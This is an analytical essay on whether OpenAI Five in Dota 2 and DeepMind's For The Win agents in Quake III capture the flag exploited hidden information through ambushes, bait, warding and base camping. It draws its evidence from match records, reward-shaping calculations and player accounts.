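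The favourable comments in these accounts are about fighting, teamwork and reactions, and none mentions a good ward. Still, a ward that looks badly placed to a human may not be. Smerity cautioned before the Benchmark that odd-looking tactics might suit the opponents OpenAI Five met in training, which were copies of itself. Such tactics might even be better than human ones, or they might work only against opponents like these. Given OpenAI's own account of the shared output, though, it is more likely that the network had not yet learned where to put at least some of the wards in August.

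The weak response to invisibility may have had more to do with the shopping script. In matches, OpenAI Five's heroes bought their main items in a fixed order whatever the enemy did, and the rule for consumables only maintained a set supply. If neither provided sentry wards or another way to reveal invisible heroes, the policy could do little once an enemy had vanished, whereas a human player would have bought what was needed.

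By the time of N0tail's comments, OpenAI Five had become much stronger. OpenAI (2019) reported that the version that beat OG won 99.9 per cent of games against the version from The International, though the games used newer rules that favoured the newer version. The complaints from August 2018 may therefore not apply to the later system. But the win rate does not show that its warding had improved, because better fighting alone could have produced most of the gain.

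### Evidence of vision denial

Neither OpenAI nor any of these observers describes a game in which OpenAI Five destroyed an enemy ward or crossed the map under smoke. Their accounts therefore do not show that vision denial happened, which is the first level of evidence for it.

OpenAI Five very likely destroyed at least one ward it detected, because it earned 0.006 points for each unit of gold. The training system multiplied this reward by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play, since heroes collect more of everything later in the game. If a ward carried a bounty of 100 gold, destroying it would have earned 0.6 points at the start of a game and about 0.22 after 20 minutes. This immediate reward could have made destroying wards easier to learn than placing them well.

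OG's replays are public, so anyone could establish the first level by counting the wards OpenAI Five destroyed in those two games. To establish the second, they would need to find an attack that succeeded because a ward was gone. To establish the third, they would need to show that OpenAI Five treated a ward overlooking its intended route differently from one with the same bounty that overlooked nothing important.

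Smoke would be better evidence because it carries no bounty, although it also makes heroes slightly faster. When the heroes used it would matter, since Berner and colleagues found that OpenAI Five used up its resources more readily than humans do. If its heroes used smoke as soon as they had it, that could be the same habit. If they regularly saved it until they were together and about to cross ground the enemy could see, that would be harder to explain without some sensitivity to the enemy's vision.

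## Ambushes and traps reported in the 2018 matches

Few accounts of OpenAI Five's 2018 matches report a specific ambush, and those that do omit what the ambushed side could see. In August 2018, the system played eight games against strong teams, winning three and losing five. The table also includes the June and October games, with game lengths from Berner and colleagues.

| Date | Opponent | Result and length | Heroes |
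|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | OpenAI staff and audience members | Four wins, 15:15 to 31:33 | Same five on both sides |
| 5 August | Commentators and former professionals | Wins in 21:38 and 24:56, loss in 35:47 | Drafted, but the audience chose OpenAI Five's heroes for the third game |
| 9 August | Team Secret, in private | Win in 17:00, losses in 48:46 and 38:55 | Drafted |
| 22 August | paiN Gaming | Loss in 52:29 | Set in advance |
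| 23 August | Chinese veterans | Loss in 45:44 | Set in advance |
| 5 October | Team Lithium, in private | Wins in 48:57, 48:16 and 31:33 | Set in advance twice, drafted once |

In a draft, the teams take turns choosing their heroes. The human players on 5 August were Blitz, Cap, Fogged, Merlini and MoonMeander, four of whom had played professionally. paiN Gaming was one of the 18 best teams in the world and had already been eliminated from The International. The Chinese team, Big God, included the veterans BurNIng and Ferrari_430, according to GosuGamers' *Five lessons learned from The International 8*. Berner and colleagues give the results, lengths and rules of the Team Secret games but do not describe the play.

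### Reported surprise kills

OpenAI made the most direct claim in June, before any of the August games, when it announced OpenAI Five. It said the system had set up successful ganks on players who overextended, meaning they went too far from the safety of their own towers. It defined a gank as moving around the map to ambush an enemy hero, and showed one in an animation. By then the system had played OpenAI and Valve employees, audience members, an amateur team and a semi-professional team. OpenAI does not say which game the ganks came from, or at what minute they happened.

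Players often use "gank" more loosely, for almost any attack by heroes who arrive from another part of the map, even if the victim sees them coming. The animation is good evidence that ganks in this sense happened. Some may plausibly have worked because the victims could not see the attackers, since players who overextend have often misjudged where their enemies are. That would be the second level of evidence, but without the victims' view it remains a guess.

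The rules of those games also made surprise easy. Neither team had wards, so a player who had walked past their own creeps and towers saw little beyond their own hero's vision range. An attacker coming from another lane would have been hidden by fog for most of the way without trying to hide. The claim therefore does not support the third level, that the agent's choice depended on what its opponents could see.

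The other well-known claim comes from Fogged, who told PC Gamer after the Benchmark that OpenAI Five would instantly start attacking and "wrap around behind you and kill you". He did not say which game or minute he meant. The move he described was not necessarily an ambush. An enemy behind a Dota 2 hero is no better hidden than one in front, and going behind a hero cuts off its retreat even in full view.

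Fogged was talking about judgement. He said human teams approach a fight wondering whether they are the stronger side, while OpenAI Five would just know. His comment is decent evidence that the system outflanked people, but not that they failed to see it coming, so even the first level is uncertain for an ambush in the strict sense. He was also describing a network that still had the inputs OpenAI later removed as "cheating".

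Merlini said OpenAI Five "dove" him (attacked him close to his own tower) just as the first wave of creeps arrived, which puts the attack in about the first minute of play. He had not expected it because players rarely do this so early. Opposing heroes usually stand in view of each other at that point, so he was probably surprised by the decision to attack rather than by an attacker he couldn't see, and a ward would have helped him little.

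PC Gamer's report also highlights a fight in the first game that Fogged started and in which OpenAI Five killed the whole human team. The report credits the result to precise play and does not give the positions of OpenAI Five's other heroes when he attacked. If some of them were in the fog, the fight would have looked a lot like bait, but there is no reason to think that the system exposed a hero on purpose.

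OpenAI describes no ambush in its reports on the Benchmark and The International. One move against paiN might have looked like a diversion. According to live comments by the games researcher Mike Cook, which the writer gwern collected on Reddit, OpenAI Five twice went for Roshan, a powerful monster that lives in a pit, and even sacrificed part of its base to do so. Before the Benchmark, Smerity had named Roshan's pit as a likely place for deception. The pit has only one entrance, so opponents can trap a team inside, and teams therefore try to kill Roshan unseen. Smerity thought such deception less likely, but still possible, in a system that had played only against bots.

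The shaped reward offers a simpler explanation. A team that kills Roshan gets the Aegis, an item that revives its holder once. OpenAI Five earned 5 points for gaining the Aegis, and a team earned 4.5 points for destroying each tower that guards the barracks. If these weights already applied in August, a team that gained the Aegis and lost one such tower gained slightly more reward than it lost, whether or not its opponents knew what it was doing. In the comments gwern relays, Cook does not mention what paiN could see.

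### Explanations that do not need fog

The players and OpenAI attributed OpenAI Five's success to its early grouping, willingness to attack and fast, coordinated play. Whether these are enough to explain a particular kill depends on where the victim was and what they were trying to do.

Suppose an attacker moves at 300 game units a second and must come within 600 units to use a spell. By day, an alert victim on open ground can see it from 1,800 units away and has four seconds to react. Human reaction time is about a quarter of a second, so the victim can turn and run, and an attacker of the same speed will not catch up. Quick reactions alone therefore do not explain a daytime kill on open ground. At night, when most heroes see only 800 units, the victim has about two-thirds of a second and may not have time to escape.

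If a second attacker blocks the victim's retreat, the victim can see both attackers and still have nowhere to go. This fits Fogged's description of heroes wrapping around behind. Victims may also choose to stay. If five heroes attack a tower, the defenders have to fight or give it up, and the attackers can win in plain sight if they are stronger.

OpenAI Five was often stronger than its opponents. Before the first two games of the Benchmark, its network estimated its chance of winning at 95 and 76 per cent from the choice of heroes alone. For the third game, the audience picked its heroes, the estimate was 2.9 per cent, and it lost. Three games are too few to show that the estimates were accurate, but the estimates make it risky to credit surprise for the two wins or for the kill count of 13 to 4 ten minutes into the first game.

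The rules helped too. OpenAI wrote that the invulnerable couriers constantly delivered healing items, so the heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to go home to recover. This led to what OpenAI called the system's signature high-pressure style. Team Secret may have faced the same style four days later. According to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI Five at this stage either won in under 20 minutes or fell behind and lost long games, and its win in 17:00 and loss in 48:46 fit that pattern.

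Cook thought the system was less aggressive against paiN because OpenAI had switched to a single courier on 18 August. If he was right, much of the earlier pressure had come from healing rather than from hidden approaches. The comparison is weak, however, because OpenAI also removed the "cheating" inputs that day, and paiN was a better team than the one at the Benchmark. If those inputs had included any information about hidden enemies, removing them could also have made the system more cautious.

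Reaction speed seems to have mattered less to the attacks than grouping did. Before the Benchmark, OpenAI slowed the system's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds and reported no sign that its play changed. The company concluded that the system's strength came more from teamwork than from reflexes. OpenAI had a motive to say this, since critics thought the reflexes unfair, but it could compare the two versions directly.

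These explanations account for most of what people reported, including Merlini's early attack and the fights over towers. They would not easily explain the daytime death of a lone hero who had no tower to defend, had a clear path home and had retreated from visible attackers earlier in the game, but none of the published claims describes such a kill.

### The advice to use the fog

Before the Benchmark, MoonMeander had argued that nobody could beat OpenAI Five on speed and precision, and that his team would have to surprise it. The humans had some success with the items and skills he mentioned. They escaped by turning invisible, and in the second game they used a spell to raise a wall of rock in front of one of OpenAI Five's heroes. The hero stood still instead of looking for a way out, and died. But PC Gamer describes no fight that the humans won by attacking out of the fog, and the audience's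 choice of heroes better explains the one game they won.

Attacks from the fog may have failed because of how the system perceived the game. On Reddit, a viewer of the OpenAI benchmark described several moments when a human's hero came into view and OpenAI Five hexed it at once, before a trained person could have registered it. A hex turns a hero into a harmless animal for a few seconds. Viewers of the paiN game made a similar complaint about how quickly the system disabled a hero called Axe.

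Fog normally lets an attacker get close before the victim can retreat. It also gives the attacker a moment to act while the victim is still working out what has happened. OpenAI Five largely removed this second advantage. In the Reddit discussion that nadipity opened in 2019, one player noted that the hero Lion needs 0.3 seconds to cast his stun after jumping next to an opponent. A system that always reacts in about 200 milliseconds can respond before the stun takes effect. A person sometimes can too, but only if they are looking at the right part of the screen and ready for the attack.

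Cook likewise said that the system's reaction time was comparable to a human's, but that its information processing was superhuman. An attacker could still arrive unseen but could not rely on the victim being slow to notice.

The professionals who beat OpenAI Five later that month do not seem to have relied on surprise attacks either. OpenAI credited paiN's win to high-level strategic pushes, which are coordinated attacks on buildings. Fog may have helped the professionals avoid fights, since a group of five is easier to avoid when it cannot see you. Berner and colleagues write that the early versions fell well behind when opponents avoided fights at the start. Such positional concealment could explain OpenAI Five's long losses to Team Secret and paiN, but no account says that either team played this way on purpose.

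### What a spectator sees

Most of these reports come from spectators rather than players. A Dota 2 broadcast normally shows both teams' heroes, including those hidden from the opposing team, so spectators can see a fight coming before either team does.

A commentator may see a trap that OpenAI Five didn't plan, because the broadcast shows heroes that are hidden from the policy. Suppose a human player is killing creeps in a lane while two of OpenAI Five's heroes walk towards her through the woods. The commentator sees all three and announces that a trap is closing. But the two heroes may last have seen her 20 seconds ago, somewhere else, and may be on their way to another lane. When they leave the woods they attack her, perhaps only because she has come into view, alone and within reach.

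Memory makes this worse, because commentators and viewers remember the approaches that end in a kill. If OpenAI Five's heroes cross the woods 40 times in a game and meet a lone opponent on five of those trips, the audience may recall five ambushes and forget the other 35 trips. OpenAI Five moved its heroes often, which would have added to this effect.

The bias can also make spectators overlook a real ambush. Because they have watched the attackers all along, they may blame the victim for walking into them, although the victim had no way of knowing they were there. Players such as Fogged and Merlini avoid this problem during a game because they see only what their own team sees, but they cannot tell whether an attacker who appeared from the fog had been waiting for them or had just arrived.

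Some viewers in 2018 had no replays they could use to correct such impressions. In the discussion of the paiN game, one wanted the replays so they could check the system's reaction times against the combat log.

One output of OpenAI's Benchmark network predicted where a hero would be six seconds later, which could have helped show what an attacker intended. OpenAI published a video of these predictions for the hero Sven. A hero moving at 300 units a second covers 1,800 units in that time, which is as far as most heroes can see by day. If the predicted position was already behind an opponent when the hero entered the woods, the meeting was probably not an accident. It might still have been an attempt to cut off a retreat, whether or not the opponent could see the hero.

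## The 2019 matches against OG and the public

OpenAI Five beat OG 2–0 in San Francisco on 13 April 2019, in games lasting 38:18 and 20:51. OG were the reigning world champions, although Irpan notes that one rating system ranked them eleventh in the world at the time. He adds that OpenAI Five had beaten the professional teams SG e-sports and Alliance 2–0 in private. The OG match is better evidence about play under fog than the August 2018 games, because by April 2019 OpenAI had removed the "cheating" inputs and improved the data on hidden heroes.

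The Register's widely read *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019) wrongly reported that OpenAI Five could see the whole map, which would have made it impossible to ambush. In the Reddit discussion that nadipity opened that week, Jonathan Raiman of OpenAI wrote that the system could not break the fog of war. The reporter may have been misled because the system received at once everything its team could see.

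### The first game

According to Player.One, OpenAI Five played Sniper, Gyrocopter, Crystal Maiden, Death Prophet and Sven against OG's Earthshaker, Witch Doctor, Viper, Shadow Fiend and Riki. OpenAI Five killed an OG hero within the first ten seconds. Berner and colleagues single out two later events, at about 5 and 18 minutes, because the network's estimate of its chance of winning changed sharply at each.

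At about 5 minutes, OG killed three of OpenAI Five's heroes in close succession and the estimate fell. Berner and colleagues call the loss of these heroes unexpected. OG's heroes may have come out of the fog, but the network could also have seen every attacker and misjudged the fight. Berner and colleagues do not describe the timing precisely enough to show whether the estimate fell as soon as the attackers came into view, which would probably mean that their presence was the surprise, or only as the heroes died, which would probably mean that the network had expected to survive. Player.One mentions early losses in the top lane, where OpenAI Five had sent Gyrocopter and Sven, and these may be the same deaths.

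The game was still close at 18 minutes, when OG led by 19 kills to 16. According to The Game Haus (2019), OG had just killed Sven and destroyed the outermost tower in the top lane, and its players asked the system for a new estimate of its chance of winning. Less than a minute later, OpenAI Five turned a fight around and estimated its chance at above 95 per cent. Berner and colleagues report that it killed three human heroes in a row, gathered its own heroes in the middle lane and marched on OG's base. Susan Zhang of OpenAI remembered the order differently, writing on Reddit that the estimate came while the game still looked even to most of the team, and that OpenAI Five won a fight shortly afterwards. She may have been thinking of a later fight.

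Neither Berner and colleagues nor The Register suggests that OpenAI Five exposed Sven on purpose, although a spectator could easily take this for bait, since Sven died, OG grew confident, and then three OG heroes died. Neither source reports who could see whom at 5 or at 18 minutes. The kills are well documented, but an ambush by either side is not, so even the first level of evidence requires checking the replay from each team's view.

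The Game Haus describes another fight in which Crystal Maiden's decision and the arrival of the rest of the team gave OpenAI Five a large gain in wealth. It says Crystal Maiden "obviously knew" the others were about to arrive. This is probably right in the sense that the copy of the network controlling Crystal Maiden received its teammates' positions at every timestep and had trained alongside copies of itself for the equivalent of thousands of years. But a hero can time a fight to its teammates' arrival whether or not the opponents see them coming, so the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI Five was using the fog of war.

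### OG's invisible hero

OG had prepared to surprise OpenAI Five. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* describes OG's first line-up as an attempt to exploit the system's perceived weaknesses against early ganks and randomness. Topson made the unorthodox choice of playing Riki, who can turn invisible, in the middle lane.

When describing the program that chose OpenAI Five's heroes, Berner and colleagues mention that OpenAI Five plays Riki differently from humans, but they do not explain how. The program used the network's estimated chance of winning for every possible pair of line-ups. OG's first choice raised OpenAI Five's estimate from 52.8 to 65.1 per cent, and the next two raised it further. OG's fourth choice, Riki, left the estimate unchanged, which means the program rated no other available hero as a better choice for OG.

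The network had learned to make these estimates in self-play, so its rating of Riki in effect assumed that another copy of OpenAI Five would control him. That makes the rating a poor guide to how dangerous he would be when Topson played him. If the copies seldom used Riki's invisibility to follow a victim or escape, OpenAI Five would have had little practice against a human who did.

OG did much better in this game than in the next. N0tail told The Register he had thought OG had the first game "for sure", and admitted the second was rough. Riki may explain the difference, but The Register does not break down OG's 19 kills by hero, and two games are too few to separate one hero's effect from everything else.

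OpenAI's engineers knew the system was weak in this area. A player on Reddit suggested training it on special exercises, such as crossing the map undetected, to fix its problems with smoke, wards and invisibility. Zhang replied that the team had tried several ways of putting it in situations where such skills were easier to learn, though her example was a weakened Roshan. Another team member thought its warding had become worse since the Benchmark.

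OpenAI Five's quick responses to enemies appearing from the fog would also have helped against Riki. nadipity explained that the responses players found unfair had less to do with reaction time than with the system's lack of surprise. To make it more human, OpenAI would have had to slow its responses to attacks from out of vision.

### What OG's players thought it knew

JerAx, another OG player, made the most specific remark about hidden information. In LiquidDota's *Jerax Interviewed after playing OpenAI*, he said that OpenAI Five was very good at bringing its heroes together to outnumber opponents. He felt that it thought a lot about "who's showing where" and how long they would need to get somewhere else. A hero who is "showing" is visible to the enemy.

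Suppose two OG heroes are visible in the bottom lane, 6,000 game units from a tower in the top lane. At 300 units a second they need 20 seconds to walk there, so unless they teleport, OpenAI Five can attack the tower with five heroes against at most three. The attack makes good use of hidden information, but only of what OpenAI Five knows about OG. It can succeed even if OG sees all five heroes coming, so JerAx's remark isn't evidence for the third level.

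JerAx also said that when OpenAI Five attacked, he would think that it "must know something that I don't", and only later realise that it had sometimes not been so smart. An opponent who thinks this way may retreat from a fight he could win, because he imagines reinforcements in the fog. The attack then works like a bluff, although the policy may simply have been aggressive and did not need to model what JerAx knew.

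### When exposing a hero pays

Berner and colleagues write that human players are often cautious when their heroes are low on health, while OpenAI Five seemed to have a finely tuned understanding of when attacking with such a hero was worth the risk. If a nearly dead hero attacks and its teammates kill two of the opponents who turn on it, spectators may well call the attack bait.

The shaped reward gives a simpler reason for such attacks. A hero's death costs 1 point. A kill brings 0.006 points per unit of gold and 0.002 per unit of experience, less the 0.6 that OpenAI subtracted. If a kill brings 250 gold and 300 experience (both assumed figures), it pays

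0.006 × 250 + 0.002 × 300 − 0.6 = 1.5

Losing one hero and killing two therefore yields −1 + 2 × 1.5 = +2.0 points, before several adjustments. Subtracting the opponents' average reward from each hero's own amounts, over five heroes, to subtracting their total. OpenAI also rewarded changes in health, with a weight of 2, and the usual factor of 0.6 for every ten minutes of play applies to all these terms. A hero with a fraction *x* of its health had a health value of

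(*x* + 1 − (1 − *x*)⁴) / 2

This is 1 at full health and about 0.4 at 20 per cent. The table shows the exchange for a hero at 20 per cent health and two opponents who start at full health, ignoring damage to anyone else.

| Term | Points for the team |
|---|---|
| One death | −1.0 |
| Two kills | +3.0 |
| Subtracting the opponents' −0.5 for two deaths and one kill | +0.5 |
| The exposed hero's remaining health | −0.8 |
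| Subtracting the opponents' −4.0 for lost health | +4.0 |
| Total | +5.7 |
| Total at 18 minutes, with the same gold and experience | +2.3 |

Berner and colleagues do not say whether a hero regained the health points when it came back to life. If it did, the total before the time adjustment would be about 3.7.

The health term also reduces the penalty for losing a wounded hero. A hero that dies from full health loses 3 points in all, and one that dies from 20 per cent loses about 1.8. But near zero health, each lost hit point carries five times the penalty it does at full health. A nearly dead hero therefore has good reason to avoid small injuries, but less reason than a healthy one to avoid dying in a worthwhile fight.

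Without the health and time terms, each kill gains the team 2.5 points and each death loses it 2.5, so exposing a hero benefits the team whenever it can expect more kills than deaths. Suppose a wounded hero lingers in the river in ten similar situations. It dies in six, and its teammates make nine kills. The team gains 2.5 × (9 − 6) = 7.5 points, an average of 0.75 per situation, and training will make lingering more likely in situations like these.

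The policy can learn this without modeling what the opponents believe. In self-play, the opponents attack wounded heroes because doing so has usually worked. The policy only has to learn that staying tends to go well when the hero is hurt and its teammates are near. Fog can improve the result, since opponents who can see the teammates are less likely to attack. If the policy can tell these situations apart by terrain and light, it may learn to linger mostly where its teammates are hidden. That behavior would meet the third level of evidence but not the fourth.

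Reward sharing also mattered. At the start of training, when team spirit was 0.3, a hero that died while its teammates made the two kills received −0.58 points, before the subtraction for the opponents. At the final setting of 1, it received +0.4. With these numbers, sacrificing itself was worthwhile for the exposed hero only when the heroes shared most of their rewards, at a team spirit above about 0.71.

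Destroying a tower could also be worth losing a hero. Each of the five heroes received 2.25 points when the team destroyed one of the outermost towers, for a total of 11.25. If a hero died far away while its teammates took such a tower, the team would have earned a large net reward. Spectators might have called that hero a decoy, but it could equally have been in the wrong place.

Some of the wounded heroes may also have attacked without hidden teammates nearby, because the network had calculated that they could kill their opponents first. The network received exact values for health, attack damage and resistance. One player on Reddit complained that working out exactly how much damage three spells and an attack would do was "out-mathing" people rather than outplaying them.

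### Playing style and intention

Berner and colleagues caution that OpenAI Five's playing style is difficult to analyse rigorously and that the shaped reward probably influenced it. Their remark about wounded heroes comes from a broad summary of human players' comments, not a measurement.

These impressions sometimes conflict. Berner and colleagues write that as OpenAI Five improved, it avoided fights and gathered resources when it was behind. JerAx told LiquidDota that it was willing to do more when behind and became very conservative when winning. They may have been describing different games or versions, but their disagreement about when the system took risks makes it hard to base a claim about bait on their accounts.

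Behaviour that looks like hiding can have another purpose. In one match, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, the heroes recharged a weapon quickly by staying out of range of enemies. A hero doing this would often be out of sight too.

Berner and colleagues write that it is often difficult to infer an agent's intentions, and they looked for evidence in the network's predictions. In the first game against OG, they tracked its predictions of whether each hero would soon help destroy a particular tower. The predictions for Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden rose when the two attacked OG's outermost tower in the bottom lane, then fell to zero when OG's heroes arrived and chased them off. OpenAI Five's creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later.

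Later, all five heroes attacked the second tower in the middle lane. Just before it fell, a few OG heroes came to save it, and most of OpenAI Five's heroes chased them a fair distance away. The predictions for those heroes dropped.

The second attack could have been bait to draw out defenders, though the network's predictions are slight evidence against this. If the policy had been using the tower as bait, and such attacks usually ended in a chase, the network should have learned to predict that its heroes would leave before the tower fell. Instead, the predictions dropped when the defenders arrived. The evidence is only slight because the network was predicting what would happen, which can differ from the policy's goal.

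The first attack could have shown whether the network anticipated hidden defenders. If it did, its predictions might have started to fall before OG's heroes came into view. Berner and colleagues report only that the predictions fell when OG chased the attackers away.

### The public Arena

OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five in an event called OpenAI Five Arena, which ran from 18 to 21 April 2019. It wanted to find out whether people could reliably exploit the system, as they had the company's earlier one-on-one bot. OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. It won 99.4 per cent of the games and lost 42, to 29 teams.

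That figure counts abandoned games as wins, and humans abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games that OpenAI Five won, in some cases straight after choosing heroes. OpenAI Five won 4,075 of the 4,117 games that people finished, or 99.0 per cent. The humans would probably have lost most of the games they abandoned, so the true rate may lie between the two figures.

The first win against OpenAI Five came after six hours and 459 games, GamesBeat reports. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won in 45 minutes with 34 kills to the system's 24. Most of the 115 players who beat the system held the game's highest rank, Immortal. One team won ten games in a row, which made up nearly a quarter of the system's losses.

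According to ONE Esports, that team won by spreading out across the lanes to attack buildings, a strategy called split-pushing, and avoiding fights with OpenAI Five's heroes. The players also killed OpenAI Five's creeps before any could reach the human base. Buildings are much harder to destroy when the attackers have no creeps nearby, so OpenAI Five's heroes could not easily break into the base even when it was undefended. The humans bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and once the ancient was exposed, they destroyed it before OpenAI Five reacted.

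As part of the method, the players used invisibility to escape ganks, and to attack buildings and run away. If OpenAI Five sent heroes to stop a lone attacker, the attacker could turn invisible while a teammate attacked a building elsewhere. The heroes then had to search for the attacker or walk back. These escapes probably worked because OpenAI Five could not see the player, so the second level of evidence is plausible here, though for a tactic used by the humans rather than by OpenAI Five.

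It is hard to say how much invisibility contributed, because the team combined it with several other things. JerAx had named split-pushing as the better answer to OpenAI Five's group attacks, and he did not mention invisibility. ONE Esports gives only the score and length of Alpha Red's win, so the ten-game streak is not good evidence about how the other 28 teams won.

OpenAI did not update the system during the Arena, so a weakness that one team found on Friday was still there on Sunday. Players compared notes on Reddit and Discord, and at least one team found a method that kept working. That gives some support to N0tail's view that OG would start winning reliably if they could play enough games. But fewer than one team in a hundred won even once, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats hand-programmed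 bots.

In a tweet that ONE Esports quotes, Brockman called the scripted parts of the system a clear weakness that more training would not change, and listed invisibility among the things the system could still learn. If he was right, its trouble with invisible heroes came at least partly from its learned policy and not only from the shopping script.

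## Waiting in the opponent's base and other For The Win tactics

DeepMind's For The Win (FTW) agents had no wards, smoke or invisible heroes, so they could exploit what opponents could not see only through positioning and timing. The best-known candidate is opponent base camping, in which an agent waits in the other team's base until that team's flag reappears. DeepMind found this behaviour, along with home base defence and teammate following, through an automatic analysis of the agents' games. The analysis recorded what each agent could see but not who could see the agent, so it does not show whether camping agents were hidden from their opponents, as they would be in an ambush.

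### How the agents trained

For each training game, the system drew one agent from the population of 30, chose three more that were mostly close to it in skill, and split the four at random into two teams of two. Partners changed from game to game, so a tactic that relied on a teammate had to work with many partners. Jaderberg and colleagues trained the agents for two billion steps, at 15 steps a second. That is about 450,000 games, which would take more than four years to play one after another.

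The 13 events that earned points were captures, pick-ups and returns of a flag by either team, and tags. None of them concerned seeing or being seen. At the start of training, being tagged counted against an agent, although Quake's standard scoring ignores it. An agent therefore had some reason to stay out of sight if that helped it avoid being tagged, but running away or tagging first would have worked equally well.

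Each agent began with random weights, positive for good events and negative for bad ones. Winning affected training only through selection, in which weaker agents copied stronger ones. Each copied weight had a 5 per cent chance of moving up or down by 20 per cent. A weight needs about four upward moves to double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), so large changes took many rounds of copying.

Within a game, the For The Win agents' rewards lost 1 per cent of their value for every step of delay. A reward's value therefore halved every 4.6 seconds, compared with every five minutes for the later versions of OpenAI Five. A tag half a minute away was worth about 1 per cent of an immediate one. This gave agents almost no direct incentive to hide and wait for an opponent who might eventually pass, although selection for winning could still have favoured agents that did.

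The agent's memory had two LSTMs that ran at different speeds, plus an external store that the agent could write to and read from. The fast LSTM updated at every step. The slow one updated every 5 to 20 steps, or about every 0.3 to 1.3 seconds, and predicted how an internal variable that guided the agent's actions would develop until the next update. In simplified form, training maximised

E[*R*] − *D*(*Q* ‖ *P*)

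where *R* is future reward, *P* is the slow network's prediction for that variable, *Q* is the fast network's version after it has taken in the newest image, and *D* measures how far apart the two are. A departure from the prediction costs something, so the agent tends to carry on with what it is doing unless a new observation makes a change worthwhile. Jaderberg and colleagues designed this "temporal hierarchy" to promote the use of memory and coherent sequences of actions.

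### How DeepMind found the behaviours

Nobody labelled any of the games by hand. The supplement to the preprint describes the following procedure.

1. For each type of agent, the researchers recorded 1,000 games in which a pair of those agents played a pair of scripted opponents called Bot 3, the middle of five skill levels.
2. They cut the games into clips of two seconds, or 30 steps. For each step, they took 56 yes-or-no facts from the game engine, including which room the agent was in, how close it was to the flags, who held them, and how many opponents it could see.
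3. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It reduced the 1,680 values of each clip to 128 numbers, and similar clips tended to get similar numbers.
4. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model to 400,000 compressed clips. This describes the data as a set of overlapping clouds of points, 32 in this case, and each cloud is one behaviour cluster.
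5. They counted how often each cluster occurred in the games of each type of agent, and in those of human players.

Suppose an agent stands in the opponents' base for two seconds while its teammate carries the opponents' flag and no opponent is in view. A clip of those two seconds becomes 30 nearly identical rows of facts. The rows contain no map coordinates, so another agent doing the same on a different map produces much the same rows, and the two clips will probably be placed in the same cluster. A ten-second wait appears as the same cluster five times in a row.

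The method groups clips without naming the groups, so Jaderberg and colleagues supplied the names, presumably after looking at what happened in the clips, and used them rather loosely. The supplement lists "home base camping" and "defensive behaviour", while the main text has "home base defence". They took "camping" from gamers, and Quake III's scripted bots have a setting called CAMPER, which is set to 0.5 for Bot 3. The FTW agents did not learn camping from these bots, because they encountered them only in evaluation games.

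The researchers also chose the 56 facts, and the clusters can reflect only differences that those facts record. Five of the facts concern which other players the agent can see, but none concerns whether those players can see the agent. The two often differ, as when an agent stands behind an opponent. An agent in the middle of the room and one tucked beside the door could produce nearly the same clip.

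### Why camping pays

Jaderberg and colleagues present opponent base camping as a sequence of four steps. The rules of the game suggest roughly this order:

1. A teammate takes the opponents' flag and carries it away.
2. The agent goes to the opponents' base, or stays there, and waits.
3. The teammate captures the flag, which immediately reappears in the opponents' base.
4. The agent picks it up and runs for home.

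The camper can also take the flag if an opponent returns it to the base.

Camping in the opponents' base can double a team's rate of scoring. If opponents are ignored and it takes *T* seconds to run from one base to the other, two partners who stay together need 2*T* seconds for each capture, there and back. If one partner heads for the opponents' base while the other carries the flag home, someone is in place when the flag reappears, and the pair can score every *T* seconds. Because this calculation leaves out the opponents, it does not consider whether they can see the camper.

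DeepMind ran a test that comes close to this. In a variant called fetch, which the agents had not trained on, two copies of an agent collected flags with no opponents on the map. The table gives the average number of flags per match over 10,000 matches, and the time per flag assuming the matches lasted the usual five minutes.

| Pair | Flags per match | Seconds per flag |
|---|---|---|
| FTW agents | 37 | 8 |
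| FTW agents without the temporal hierarchy | 23 | 13 |
| Population-trained agents with Quake's standard points | 14 | 21 |
| Scripted bots | 14 | 21 |
| Self-play agents with Quake's standard points | 9 | 33 |

Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the FTW agents' lead to a coordination strategy that the versions without the hierarchy did not learn. They don't say that this strategy was camping, but alternating between the bases would produce a gap of about this size, and the agents that scored fastest were also the ones that camped. Agents without the hierarchy reached only 30 flags even when they trained on fetch itself. Better navigation could account for part of the difference. The FTW agents had an efficient way of collecting flags that worked without opponents to hide from.

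The steep discounting also fits this explanation. A pick-up due in 4 seconds is worth 55 per cent of an immediate one, falling to 30 per cent at 8 seconds and 5 per cent at 20 seconds. An agent trained this way should be much more likely to wait when its teammate is nearly home than when the flag may be gone for a while.

### How often agents camped

Jaderberg and colleagues include a bar chart of how often FTW agents, FTW agents without the hierarchy, self-play agents and humans camped per game, but they don't give the numbers. They write that they observed camping only in FTW agents with the hierarchy, but they also call it a well-known human tactic, so "only" presumably refers to the agents. If the human data come from the warm-up games against Bot 3, which the 40 participants played twice each, the human bars are based on far fewer games than the 1,000 for each type of agent.

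Camping appeared only in the agents with the slower memory, but this does not show that it requires planning. The slow network updated at least every 1.3 seconds, which is shorter than many waits for a flag. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of running at two speeds, because the version without the hierarchy used a single ordinary LSTM and appears to have lacked the external memory as well. The penalty for departing from a prediction may have been enough to keep an agent in place for a few seconds when a simpler network would have wandered off.

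### Whether the camper hides

The opponent's base is a poor place to hide because, on the indoor maps, the flag stands in the same room as the points where that team's players reappear after a tag. An agent waiting there is therefore likely to meet opponents, who may tag it. But it may tag them first as they reappear, which earns reward under most agents' weights and gives it another reason to be there.

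Camping could turn into an ambush if the opponents have taken the FTW team's flag, because their carrier will try to bring it home to the room where the camper is waiting. A camper beside the entrance, out of the carrier's view, could tag the carrier on the way in and save its own team's flag. The rules make this worthwhile, and it may well have happened in thousands of games. However, Jaderberg and colleagues describe no such tag, and they define camping only as waiting for the flag.

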